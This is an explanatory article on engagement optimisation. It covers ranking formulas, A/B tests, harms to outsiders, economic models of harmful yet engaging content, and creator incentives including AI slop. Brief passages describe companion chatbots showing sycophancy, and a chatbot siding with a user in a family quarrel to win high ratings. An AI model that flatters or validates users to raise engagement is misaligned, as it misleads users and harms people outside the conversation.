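# Externalities of engagement optimisation: how platform metrics shape AI-generated content and model behaviour

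## What is engagement optimisation, and whom does it leave out?

Engagement optimisation means choosing content, product features or an AI model's behaviour because they raise measured engagement. Engagement is recorded user activity, such as likes, views, comments, replies, time spent and return visits. The practice developed on social networks and video services, most of which earn their money from advertising. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators can record similar activity.

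In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that platforms rely on engagement counts because actions such as likes and skipped videos give them feedback on every post. A company's broader goals, such as revenue, contented users or some civic good, don't determine which post to show one person at one moment. Cooper and Arnao, researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, add that user actions are a reliable sign of attention, which platforms sell to advertisers.

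Companies use different mixes of signals. According to Narayanan, Facebook has used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, YouTube uses how long it expects a person to watch a video, and TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time. YouTube used to favour the videos that people were most likely to click. That rewarded misleading thumbnails, and around 2012 the company switched to watch time. *Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the view that the change served viewers, because people tend to finish videos they find worthwhile. Longer viewing also gives an advertising business more to sell. Clicks and watch time both measure only what viewers do.

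### Three points where a count becomes a decision

Companies use these counts when they rank content, when they pay creators, and when they train or release an AI model.

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks the items each user sees, such as the rows of films on a Netflix home page. On a large platform, it first narrows an enormous stock of posts to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. It then predicts how the user would respond to each one and uses those predictions to score and rank them.

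X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its main feed, so outsiders to the company can follow the arithmetic. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through that code, the ranking model makes about sixty predictions for each post. Most are probabilities that this particular viewer will take some action, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each prediction *p* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

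score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Social Media Today lists the weights, drawing on work by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson. For one viewer and one post, with invented probabilities, four of the terms work out like this:

| Predicted action by the viewer | Weight | Invented probability | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.100 |
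| Copy the post's link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |

The four terms add up to about 0.227. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to running totals, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also rare, so a prediction of one needs a large weight to affect the score. After adding the terms, X makes further adjustments, for instance to keep one author from filling the feed, and separate rules can hide a post altogether.

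Companies often decide whether to keep a change to such a system by running an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. For example, an online shop might show half its visitors a green "buy" button and the other half a blue one, then keep the colour that sells more. A platform can test two sets of ranking weights the same way, comparing time spent or the number of people who open the app each day.

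Platforms that share advertising revenue or pay bonuses according to views tie a creator's income to the same counts, which gives the creator a direct reason to make whatever draws views. Reach is worth money even without a bonus, but it is very uneven. Narayanan cites a 2022 paper which found that the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos drew 76% of its views, and that the most popular video had on average 64 times the views of the account's median video. One way creators can respond is to produce a lot, at lower quality if necessary, and hope that a few items become popular each month. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, notes that most people post without expecting any money. He thinks Facebook's attempts to attract creators with payments often backfired because the payments often attracted people the company didn't want.

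Engagement data can change an AI model itself. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected data to change its behaviour. For example, a bank might fine-tune a general chatbot on its best customer-service conversations so that it answers as the bank's staff would. A reward model is trained to predict which responses people prefer, and its scores then help to train another model. Its training data can come from chatbots that show users two answers side by side and ask which is better. From many such choices, the reward model learns to score answers that nobody has rated. A developer can use thumbs-up votes, length of conversation or next-day return visits to pick fine-tuning data, to build a reward model, or to choose between two finished versions of a chatbot in an A/B test. A recommender system chooses among existing posts, whereas training changes what the model will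 write in later conversations, including those with people who never voted.

The Center for Humane Technology's *How Does Design Impact Our Experience of Technology?* argues that companion chatbots already follow the social media pattern. It cites their unlimited sessions and their sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts warrant. It also says that longer use yields more training data. The Center is a campaign group, and it infers the companies' aims from their products' design.

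### Harm to the user and harm to someone else

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision and that the decision-maker does not pay for or receive. Pollution is the textbook case. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that a polluting firm weighs its own costs and profits but not the losses of a home owner near the smokestack, so it produces more than it would if it bore the full cost. An internality is a cost that people impose on themselves but don't consider when they choose. If a smoker ignores the risk of lung disease when lighting up, their own disease is an internality, while the illness of a child who breathes the smoke is an externality.

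An online video can harm the person who watches it or someone else. A viewer might spend eleven minutes on a video that promises an astonishing ending and has none, and regret watching it. Another video might falsely claim that a named dentist was convicted of fraud. Its viewers find it gripping, watch for eleven minutes and share it, and the dentist, who neither watched the video nor agreed to anything, loses patients. Each viewing of either video adds the same eleven minutes to the platform's total.

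*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports on a 2020 field experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers paid some participants to cut their use of social media and gave others a tool for setting their own time limits. Combining the results with an economic model, they estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The participants were volunteers recruited through Facebook advertisements, and the experiment predates much of the growth in short video, so the figure may not apply to today's feeds. The researchers also warn against reading it as proof that social media harms consumers overall, since people can use a product more than they would like and still value it highly. They add that one person's overuse may lead friends to use more, in which case the internality also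 creates an externality.

A company can see some of the harm it does to users in its own data, because users who feel cheated may eventually leave. Narayanan reports that in a long-running Facebook test, sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. According to Cunningham, when Facebook ranked posts with misleading or exaggerated titles lower, most experiments showed that more users kept coming back in the long run. A company therefore has a selfish reason to repair some of this harm, though it may do so slowly.

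By contrast, he says that demoting abuse, hate speech and similar material often reduces return visits. He has published little evidence for this, and he doubts the one study he cites. If he is right, a platform that followed only its return-visit figures would demote misleading headlines but leave much of the abuse in place.

### Four groups of outsiders

An outsider is someone affected by a platform's or model's output who takes no part in the interaction that the metric counts. The term describes a person's relation to a particular interaction, so the dentist is an outsider to each viewing of the false story even though she may well have an account on the platform that spread it.

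Engagement optimisation most clearly leaves out the people depicted in AI-generated content, such as the dentist or anyone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake. "Deepfake" usually refers to synthetic media that depicts an identifiable real person. That person may not know the image exists, while the tool that made it records the request as satisfied.

A second group is the people in a user's life, such as partners, parents, colleagues and friends. A man might describe a quarrel with his sister to a chatbot and ask who was right. The chatbot has only his version. If it takes his side, he may rate the answer highly and come back the next day, while his sister has to deal with a brother who is surer he was right.

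Engagement optimisation also leaves out the wider public, who depend on journalism, science and honest reviews whether or not they use the platforms that now distribute them. Narayanan argues that recommender systems weaken these fields by applying a logic suited to entertainment and ignoring each field's own standards of quality. He regards news as the field where this effect is most widely observed, and a *Nature* study by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), summarised by Nature Asia, offers some experimental support there. It found that people assigned to X's algorithmic feed engaged more with the platform, and that this feed demoted traditional news outlets. These findings cover what users saw and did, so they don't show how much people who never open X lose when news outlets reach fewer readers there.

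Pressure to join a platform harms non-users in another way. A student whose classmates arrange everything on one app misses out by staying off it. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* describes this pressure as a negative externality of the market's growth, and *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* estimates its size in experiments with college students. People who dislike a platform may end up joining anyway, as in the economic model that Richard Holden discusses in UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)*. The company then counts a reluctant joiner as a new active user, so its figures show growth even though that person has been harmed.

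### Why the figures can miss them entirely

A metric built from user actions doesn't count losses to people who take none of those actions. The dentist produces no watch time, and the sister can't rate the reply because only the person in the conversation can.

X's formula shows that negative signals do not solve this. The weight on reports is large, but it multiplies the predicted chance that the person viewing the post will report it. If the model predicts that the dentist is likely to report the false story, the formula uses that prediction to push the story down in her own feed, but not in her patients' feeds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that reports may still have an effect elsewhere, through moderation or later training of the model.

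A/B tests have a related limitation. Suppose a platform tests a ranking change that spreads the story more widely. Users in the test group see the story more often and stay longer, so the change looks good. Neither group's figures include the dentist's lost income. If she has an account, she is assigned to a group at random. If she is in the control group and quits in disgust, her departure counts against the old version.

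An A/B test misses harm to the public, Narayanan explains, because it assumes that what happens to one user does not affect the others. Let *a* and *b* be average use in the test and control groups, and suppose the change damages something everyone shares, which lowers use by *h* in both groups. The measured effect is (*a* − *h*) − (*b* − *h*), which equals *a* − *b*. The damage cancels out however large *h* is, and running the test for longer does not reveal it.

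Outsiders can reach a company in other ways, such as through complaints, lawsuits, the press and regulators. Cunningham says platforms often spend around 5% of their total costs on content moderation, partly from a sense of duty and partly to avoid trouble with advertisers and governments. Companies can also ask users to think of others. Narayanan recounts that in early 2021 Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote them. The first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook adopted a weaker version.

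### What engagement gets right

Engagement still has some value as a measure. Meta says that most people on Facebook have more posts available than they could browse in one session, so some ordering is unavoidable. People also tend to stay longer with a feed ranked by engagement than with one in date order. In Meta's 2020 experiments, which Cunningham cites, switching users to a chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. He adds that users with ranked feeds are typically also more likely to keep returning over the long run, which is harder to explain by momentary temptation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, also argues that higher retention should reflect greater benefit to consumers, although the study itself measures how recommendations affect what people choose to watch. Engagement ranking also serves niche interests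 well. Narayanan gives the example of restaurants in Princeton, New Jersey. The town is too small to support a dedicated food account, but TikTok can still find the few relevant videos for someone who wants them.

Externalities can also be positive. Helbling gives the example of research, which adds to knowledge that other firms and later inventors use without paying. Online, a recommended video on resuscitation may teach a viewer what to do when a stranger collapses. The stranger's survival doesn't add to the video's watch time, so a platform that ranks by watch time won't show the video more often because of it.

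## Why can engagement rise while people are made worse off?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an assumption called revealed preference. Under this assumption, someone who watches a second video must have found it worth the time. A platform that ranks posts by engagement makes the same inference. The inference is wrong when people choose things they would rather not have chosen, and it leaves out anyone who had no choice to make.

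### What people do and what they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps after a guest has eaten nearly all of it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without worrying.

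Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, while the thoughtful self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. They treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones. They also assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any failure comes from misreading their behaviour.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there. Each item brings an average value *v* and costs *W*, which is what the user's time would be worth elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that the user still wants more, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second phase the user has had enough, but carries on for as long as the items appeal to the impulsive self. Each item does so with probability *p*, which the authors call the content's moreishness. This phase adds *p*/(1 − *p*)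 items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. Together, the two phases give:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* lengthens the session and lowers its value. The table uses invented numbers, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1:

| Content | Items the user wants | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
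| Starting point (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer (*q* = 8/9, *p* = 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.92) | – | – | 0 | 0 |

A platform that looked only at session length could not distinguish content that holds interest for longer from content that is merely more moreish. Both lengthen the visit from five items to nine, but the first raises the user's net value by 80% and the second cuts it by 40%. Making content even more moreish keeps lengthening the session until the visit is no longer worth making, and then the user stays away. If moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting with the longest sessions provably leaves the user with a net value of zero.

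Design can have the same effect as content. Autoplay makes a feed harder to stop watching because the next video starts before the user has thought about whether to continue, while a reminder to take a break makes stopping easier. Sessions can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to impulse. Someone who wants to pair earphones with a phone will spend more time on three poor videos than on one short, clear one, and will learn less from them.

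Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that engagement can still be useful. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, picking content by engagement comes close to picking it by value. A platform can also check how many people visit, since long sessions among a shrinking number of visitors suggest moreish content. The model shows what could happen and uses no data from real platforms, though Allcott and colleagues' estimate of overuse suggests that the gap between engagement and value can be large. The model also contains only one person, so every loss in it is an internality.

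### When harmful content pays

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) assumes that the platform seeks profit rather than its users' well-being. The platform chooses what share of its feed is harmful, meaning content that lowers the user's own well-being, and users then choose how long to stay. An ad-funded platform's revenue depends on how long users stay, how many ads they see in that time and the price of each ad. Harmful content can be profitable when it complements time spent, meaning that it makes an extra minute more attractive even though it makes the visit as a whole less valuable.

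Suppose a woman opens an app to look at her friends' photographs. She stays for thirty minutes, and the visit is worth $1 to her. The next evening she finds a stranger's insulting reply to one of her comments. Walking away from the insult feels worse than answering it, so she stays for fifty minutes and advertisers pay for the extra time, but this visit is worth only 40 cents to her.

A subscription service would charge her the same fee however long she stayed. She would pay at most what her visits are worth to her, and the insult lowers that from $1 to 40 cents an evening. The service would therefore earn more without the insult.

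This result depends on there being no network effects, meaning that one user's benefit doesn't depend on how active the others are. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that with network effects, a subscription service may want harmful content too. The content makes users more active, and subscribers may pay more for a more active platform. That can outweigh the direct loss if the service has many subscribers and they aren't very sensitive to price. The appendix also shows why a platform funded by advertising might display harmful content and publicly remove some of it. Users may enjoy seeing rule-breakers punished, and so spend more time there.

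Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, model two platforms that compete for users and each choose what share of their content is harmful but engaging. Making users more aware of the harm can benefit all of them, but may increase the dominant platform's market share.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used an experiment to test whether unpleasant content holds people's attention. They recruited 742 users in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at American adults on desktop computers. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks without changing anything. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies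 on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 participants chosen at random.

Software scored each piece of text by predicting what fraction of human raters would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to put people off a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. (One of the researchers gives the threshold as 0.2 in a summary for ProMarket.) Other posts moved up to fill the gap, usually within half a second. The recruitment material never mentioned toxicity. The platforms kept offering the filtered group as much toxic material as before, so their algorithms apparently did not respond to the filtering.

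The extension hid about 7% of what the platforms tried to show. Participants with the filter spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9.2% drop), and Facebook offered them 27% fewer ads. Time on YouTube fell by 6.8%. Time on Twitter did not change significantly, although people opened it less often. The average toxicity of participants' own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, which matters to the people who would have read them.

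Meanwhile, they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social networking sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. This was about equal to the combined drop in time on Facebook and YouTube. A company that cleans up its feed may lose users' time to its rivals, even if people spend no less time on social media overall.

Advertisers could remove the incentive by paying less to appear beside abuse, but the researchers have only anecdotal evidence for this. Many advertisers voiced concern after Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022. The average price of a thousand ad views there fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024.

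The experiment was limited to heavy desktop users, and the extension did not work on their phones. In a stricter analysis that allowed for each person's behaviour being similar from day to day, the overall fall in engagement was only marginally significant, though the fall on Facebook remained significant.

Two much larger trials found no effect on engagement. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) tested filters on Nextdoor, a network where neighbours post under their real names, with 100,000 users in each trial. In the second trial, the filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Visits, posts viewed and ads viewed did not change significantly, even though the trial was large enough to detect very small effects.

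Part of the explanation may be that Nextdoor had fewer harmful comments to hide. In the first trial, members without the filter saw an average of about two comments a month that someone had reported as hurtful or harmful, out of roughly 360 comment views. The second trial used a toxicity threshold of 0.7, much more lenient than 0.3. The Facebook results give some indirect support to Cunningham's claim that demoting abuse reduces return visits to platforms, but the Nextdoor results give none.

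Neither set of results shows whether the users were better off. To investigate this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate online survey with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts later. People seemed to want more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one, which suggests that they disliked hateful posts even though toxicity drew more clicks. Swearing made no clear difference to the amount they wanted.

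A later experiment gives a reason to doubt that toxic posts harm the people who read them. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues gave a similar extension to desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit and followed 664 of them. After six weeks, participants whose extension hid toxic posts reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression, an increase of 0.15 standard deviations. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen non-toxic content had no such effect. The filtered group also felt lonelier. The researchers think the filter removed part of what participants' friends and political allies were talking about.

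So a reader may get something out of a toxic post, such as a sense of company, while the person it insults may be badly hurt. Neither extension experiment measured that harm. The mental health researchers cite evidence that reducing hateful content online can reduce hate crimes offline, so hiding such posts could help outsiders while making some readers feel worse.

### An example that counts outsiders

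In this hypothetical example, a platform is choosing between two versions of its feed. All amounts are in the same unit of money.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from engagement | 10 | 12 |
| Value to users | 8 | 7 |
| Cost to outsiders | 0 | 3 |
| Welfare of users and outsiders together | 8 | 4 |

The platform picks B because it earns 2 more, but the combined welfare of users and outsiders falls from 8 to 4. Users lose 1 and outsiders lose 3.

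Version A is still better when the company's revenue is counted as a benefit, because the total for everyone is 18 under A and 16 under B. An analyst who added up revenue and user value but left out the outsiders would get 18 for A and 19 for B, and would recommend the wrong version. Measuring users' satisfaction better wouldn't correct this error.

A subscription fee wouldn't protect outsiders either. A service that charged users what its feed was worth to them would choose A over B, since users value A at 8 and B at 7. Now add a version C, which users value at 9 but which harms outsiders by 3. The subscription service would choose C, and the combined welfare of users and outsiders would fall from 8 to 6. This could happen with a paid image generator if its customers enjoyed making pictures of people who hadn't agreed to appear in them. Charging users gives a company a reason to care about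 what they value, but not about harm to the people in the pictures, who aren't paying.

### Students who would pay to switch off a platform

Harm to outsiders is hard to quantify because they buy nothing from which to infer it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues found a way to estimate it for people who stay off a platform that others around them use. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which they published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025, reports on experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023, first about TikTok and then about Instagram.

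The researchers asked students who used a platform about giving it up for four weeks under three conditions. First, the student would leave alone while everyone else stayed. Second, the student would leave after the researchers had asked all the other participating students at the university to leave too, in return for payment. Third, the student would decide whether to deactivate every participating student's account, including their own. People who didn't use the platform answered only a version of the third question.

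| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Users, when others are asked to leave too | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Users, deciding for everyone | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Non-users, deciding for everyone | would pay $65 | would pay $39 |
| Users and non-users together, deciding for everyone | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

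The same economists give the combined figures of $43 and $9 in a June 2026 policy brief for Brookings, where they argue for restricting design features that make people afraid of being left out.

To find each amount, the researchers offered students a series of choices, such as deactivating for $100 or keeping the account, and adjusted the offer until they had narrowed the answer to a $20 range. A computer would draw a random payment, and a student selected for the study would get that payment if it was higher than the lowest amount they had accepted. This gave students a reason to be honest, because asking for more than they needed could not raise the payment but could make them miss a worthwhile offer.

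In the third condition, one randomly selected student would make the decision, and the researchers would pay each of the others just enough to make up for losing the account. These payments were meant to stop students from deciding out of concern for their classmates. If the deciding student went back to the platform early, the break would end for everyone and that student would receive no payment.

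The answers are consistent if being left out makes students worse off. If we set a student's well-being at zero when nobody on campus uses TikTok, using it while others do is worth −$24, because the average user would pay $24 for nobody to use it. The same user would need $55 to quit while others stayed, so being left out is worth $55 less, or −$79. Staying on TikTok is therefore better than quitting alone, though both are worse than nobody using it. For Instagram, the same calculation gives −$6 for using it and −$53 for being left out.

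The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer not to exist. The product's value is usually measured by how much a user would need to be paid to quit alone, here $55, but that amount treats the fear of exclusion as part of the product's benefit. Engagement figures have a similar flaw.

Users' answers varied a good deal around the averages. On the third question, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone leave, so most Instagram users in the sample would not. Among users who preferred a world without the platform, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out when asked why they still used it. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, which people can ignore without losing touch with friends. Users valued those apps even when deciding for everyone, so the negative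 figures for social media are less likely to come from a general dislike of technology or from the wording of the questions.

There are several reasons to treat the dollar amounts with caution:

- **Who took part.** Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused may value the platforms more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed.
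- **Whether the choice was real.** The campus-wide break depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students. The researchers never managed this, so it never took place. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of success at 45% on average, and the researchers concede that their approach came close to deception.
- **How many non-users there were.** The Instagram sample contained 25 non-users, far too few for a reliable average. The TikTok sample contained 336 alongside 371 users, a higher proportion than among the students who started the survey. If non-users made up a third of the sample, the combined figure would be about $38 instead of $43.
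- **How the question was put.** When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, well below the 60% who would pay for a four-week break on campus.

The experiment also measured the value of having the platforms at all and didn't test any change to how they rank posts, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from engagement optimisation. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* does point out that companies can gain by making it more unpleasant not to use their products. Its example is the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so everyone can see who doesn't own one.

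The students' loss is a different kind of harm from being depicted or defamed. A student who feels left out of TikTok can join, though they would then be using something they would rather did not exist. Opening an account would not help the falsely accused dentist, because her patients could still see the video. The experiment did not cover harm like hers or study AI-generated content, so its dollar figures can't be used to estimate how much a deepfake harms the person in it.

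## How do likes and payments change what creators make?

A ranking formula selects from existing posts and also affects which posts people make next, because creators who want to be seen find out what it ranks highly. A creator who wants longer watch times can film something worth watching, or can promise a shocking ending and keep delaying it.

### A game between creators

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this choice as a game. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality *Q* and how much gaming *G* to put into it. Gaming means tricks such as clickbait headlines or deliberate outrage, which raise engagement but make the item worse for the user. It is also the cheaper way to raise engagement. The game has four stages:

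1. All creators choose *Q* and *G* at the same time and pay the cost of making their items.
2. A user arrives, who has a certain tolerance for tricks.
3. The platform rules out any item that would leave this user worse off than not looking at it. From the rest, it recommends the one with the highest engagement.
4. The user looks at the item, and its creator receives a prize worth 1. The other creators get nothing.

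One of their examples is Twitter, which counted retweets without separating plain ones from those with a comment added. Offensive language is a cheap way to attract comments, while earning plain retweets takes careful work such as fact-checking. In this example:

engagement = *Q* + *G*

creator's cost = *Q* + *γG*

user's benefit = *Q* − *G*/*t* + *α*

Here *γ* (less than 1) is the cost of a unit of gaming relative to that of a unit of quality, *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, and *α* is the value to the user of an item made with no effort.

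A creator competing for the prize adds gaming first because it takes less effort than quality. Once gaming has cancelled out the user's benefit, adding more would make the platform drop the item, so the creator has to add quality to compensate. Quality and gaming therefore rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are alike and gaming takes some effort, an item with more gaming never has less quality than one with less. A carefully researched documentary with a lurid thumbnail would fit this pattern.

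The table shows the example for two creators, with *t* = 1 and *α* = 1. The creators are in what economists call a Nash equilibrium, where each is making the best possible response to the other. Where the platform rewards effort, creators vary their effort at random, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable choice. The figures are averages for the item the user sees.

| How the platform ranks | Cost of gaming (*γ*) | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User's benefit |
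|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0 or 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Under engagement ranking, making tricks more expensive lowers quality, because no creator will spend more than the prize of 1 and tricks use up part of that. If tricks are free, a creator can spend the whole amount on quality. If each unit of tricks costs *γ* = 0.5, an item with quality *Q* also carries *Q* + 1 units of tricks and costs 1.5*Q* + 0.5 in total, so its quality can't exceed one third.

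*Clickbait vs. Quality* therefore suggests that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, as X has done, because creators would spend less effort working out how to game them. But higher quality doesn't always leave users better off. In the table, when tricks take no effort, quality is much higher, but gaming increases so much that the user's benefit falls from 0.08 to zero.

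In this example, random ranking gives the user more value than engagement ranking does, because creators have no reason to use tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this happens whenever all users are alike and effortless content has some value to them. Their comparison assumes that creators have already adjusted to random ranking, so it doesn't mean that shuffling today's posts would help anyone. With two kinds of user, either method can be better. In the cases they constructed, engagement ranking was better when the two groups had fairly similar tolerance for tricks and worse when their tolerance was very different.

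Ranking by engagement can give a platform less engagement than ranking by quality would. This can happen when users differ widely in their tolerance and form enough separate groups. Each creator then aims at one group, and winning a small group doesn't justify spending much on quality. The problem doesn't arise when all users are alike. Platforms can't observe quality directly, but they can ask users about it.

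The model leaves out harm to third parties. Its creators limit their use of tricks, or improve quality to offset them, only because tricks put users off. A trick that harms only a third party, such as a false story about a dentist, doesn't put users off, so a creator can use more of it without improving the item.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and gaming in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They used the anger that readers saw in a tweet as a measure of gaming and its number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the personalised feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For non-political tweets in chronological feeds, there was no significant link. Likes are a poor measure of quality here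 because they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones.

### Do people learn from likes?

Creators in the game calculate what will win. Unpaid users may simply do more of whatever brought them attention last time.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) tests this idea with a model from research on how animals learn from rewards. In more than a million posts by over 4,000 people, users timed their posts to maximise their average rate of likes, given the effort of posting and the other things they could have been doing. An online experiment with 176 people, on a site that imitated a social network, confirmed that likes changed their behaviour. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* found that a mixture of reward learning and habit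 best fit the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. Frequent posters were more habitual, while younger people and women adapted more to the response they got.

Srinivasan (2023) used data on two billion Reddit posts and a sample of TikTok posts, and found that people more than doubled their rate of posting for a month after one of their posts went viral. They did so although neither site pays most of its users.

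A small group of users may account for much of this kind of increase. In a large field experiment on Twitter, described in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, most users did not significantly change their behaviour when they received more engagement, but some posted much more, spent longer on the platform and engaged more with other people's posts. The researchers suggest that platforms could increase activity by targeting these users.

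By contrast, Nitsch, Wertenbroch and Plassmann (2024), in *Why People Post*, analysed more than 1.2 million posts by about 3,500 users and found that people posted again sooner after getting fewer likes. They argue that a disappointing post lowers people's sense of their current status, which they then try to restore. This need not contradict Srinivasan, who studied rare viral successes rather than ordinary variation between posts. If both are right, the very uneven reach of posts could keep people posting, because both the rare hits and the many misses encourage them to post again.

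These studies mostly measure how often people post, but William Brady and his colleagues studied what people post. Their 2021 paper in *Science Advances* examined whether people learn from others online to express more moral outrage. According to Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*, the users who learned to be more outraged over time were mostly politically moderate.

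### When making content costs almost nothing

Anyone who posts for money has to weigh the cost of each item against its small chance of becoming popular. Suppose one video in a thousand is a hit that earns $500 and the rest earn nothing, so a video earns 50 cents on average. If each video costs $50 to make, the creator would lose money on average. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, the average profit is 40 cents per video, and someone who posts 10,000 videos can expect to make $4,000. About ten of those videos would be hits, and the other 9,990 would still take up space in people's feeds and search results.

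AI slop follows this logic. The term means low-quality AI-generated content produced in bulk, usually to collect views or payments. The news site 404 Media has called it a brute force attack on platforms' algorithms. In a brute force attack, the attacker tries every possible combination, as a burglar might with a lock.

Platforms' payment rules can strengthen the incentive. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a paper on how people understand AI slop, describes TikTok's Creator Rewards Program as based mainly on virality. It gives the threshold, as of August 2026, as 100,000 views in the past 30 days. A creator with 95,000 views has a reason to post a few more videos, and AI makes that easy. The paper also notes that large platforms both pay creators and build AI tools for them.

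Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model what cheap production does to a whole market. A consumer's benefit from buying an item is:

benefit = *θq* − *p* − *β* ln(1 + *ηD*)

The first part is the item's quality *q* multiplied by how much this consumer cares about it, *θ*. The price is *p*. The last part is the cost of clutter, which grows with the total volume of AI content, *D*. *β* depends on how much trouble clutter causes people looking for something good, and *η* sets the scale. This cost is an externality that falls on every buyer, including people who want only human work.

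In the model, the cost of human work rises steeply with quality. AI work is cheap, but its quality can't exceed a fixed ceiling. This divides creators into three groups. The least skilled leave the market, those in the middle use AI and all produce work at its ceiling, and the most skilled keep working without it. Nobody makes work that is only a little better than the AI's, because it would cost far more to produce but sell for only slightly more. Zhang and Zhang call this gap in quality the "middle-class hollow".

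Their simulation assumes that AI work costs 5% as much as human work and reaches at most 65% of the human quality level. When AI work becomes available, the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4% to 48.2%, mostly because cheap AI work attracts people who previously bought nothing. The share who buy human work falls only from 14.4% to 12.8%, although human creators have to cut their prices. Total welfare more than triples.

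A second simulation follows 50 human creators over 200 periods. Their number drops almost to zero between periods 40 and 60, because they lose income faster than they can learn new skills. About 18% of the original number survive, mostly people who shifted from technical skill towards originality.

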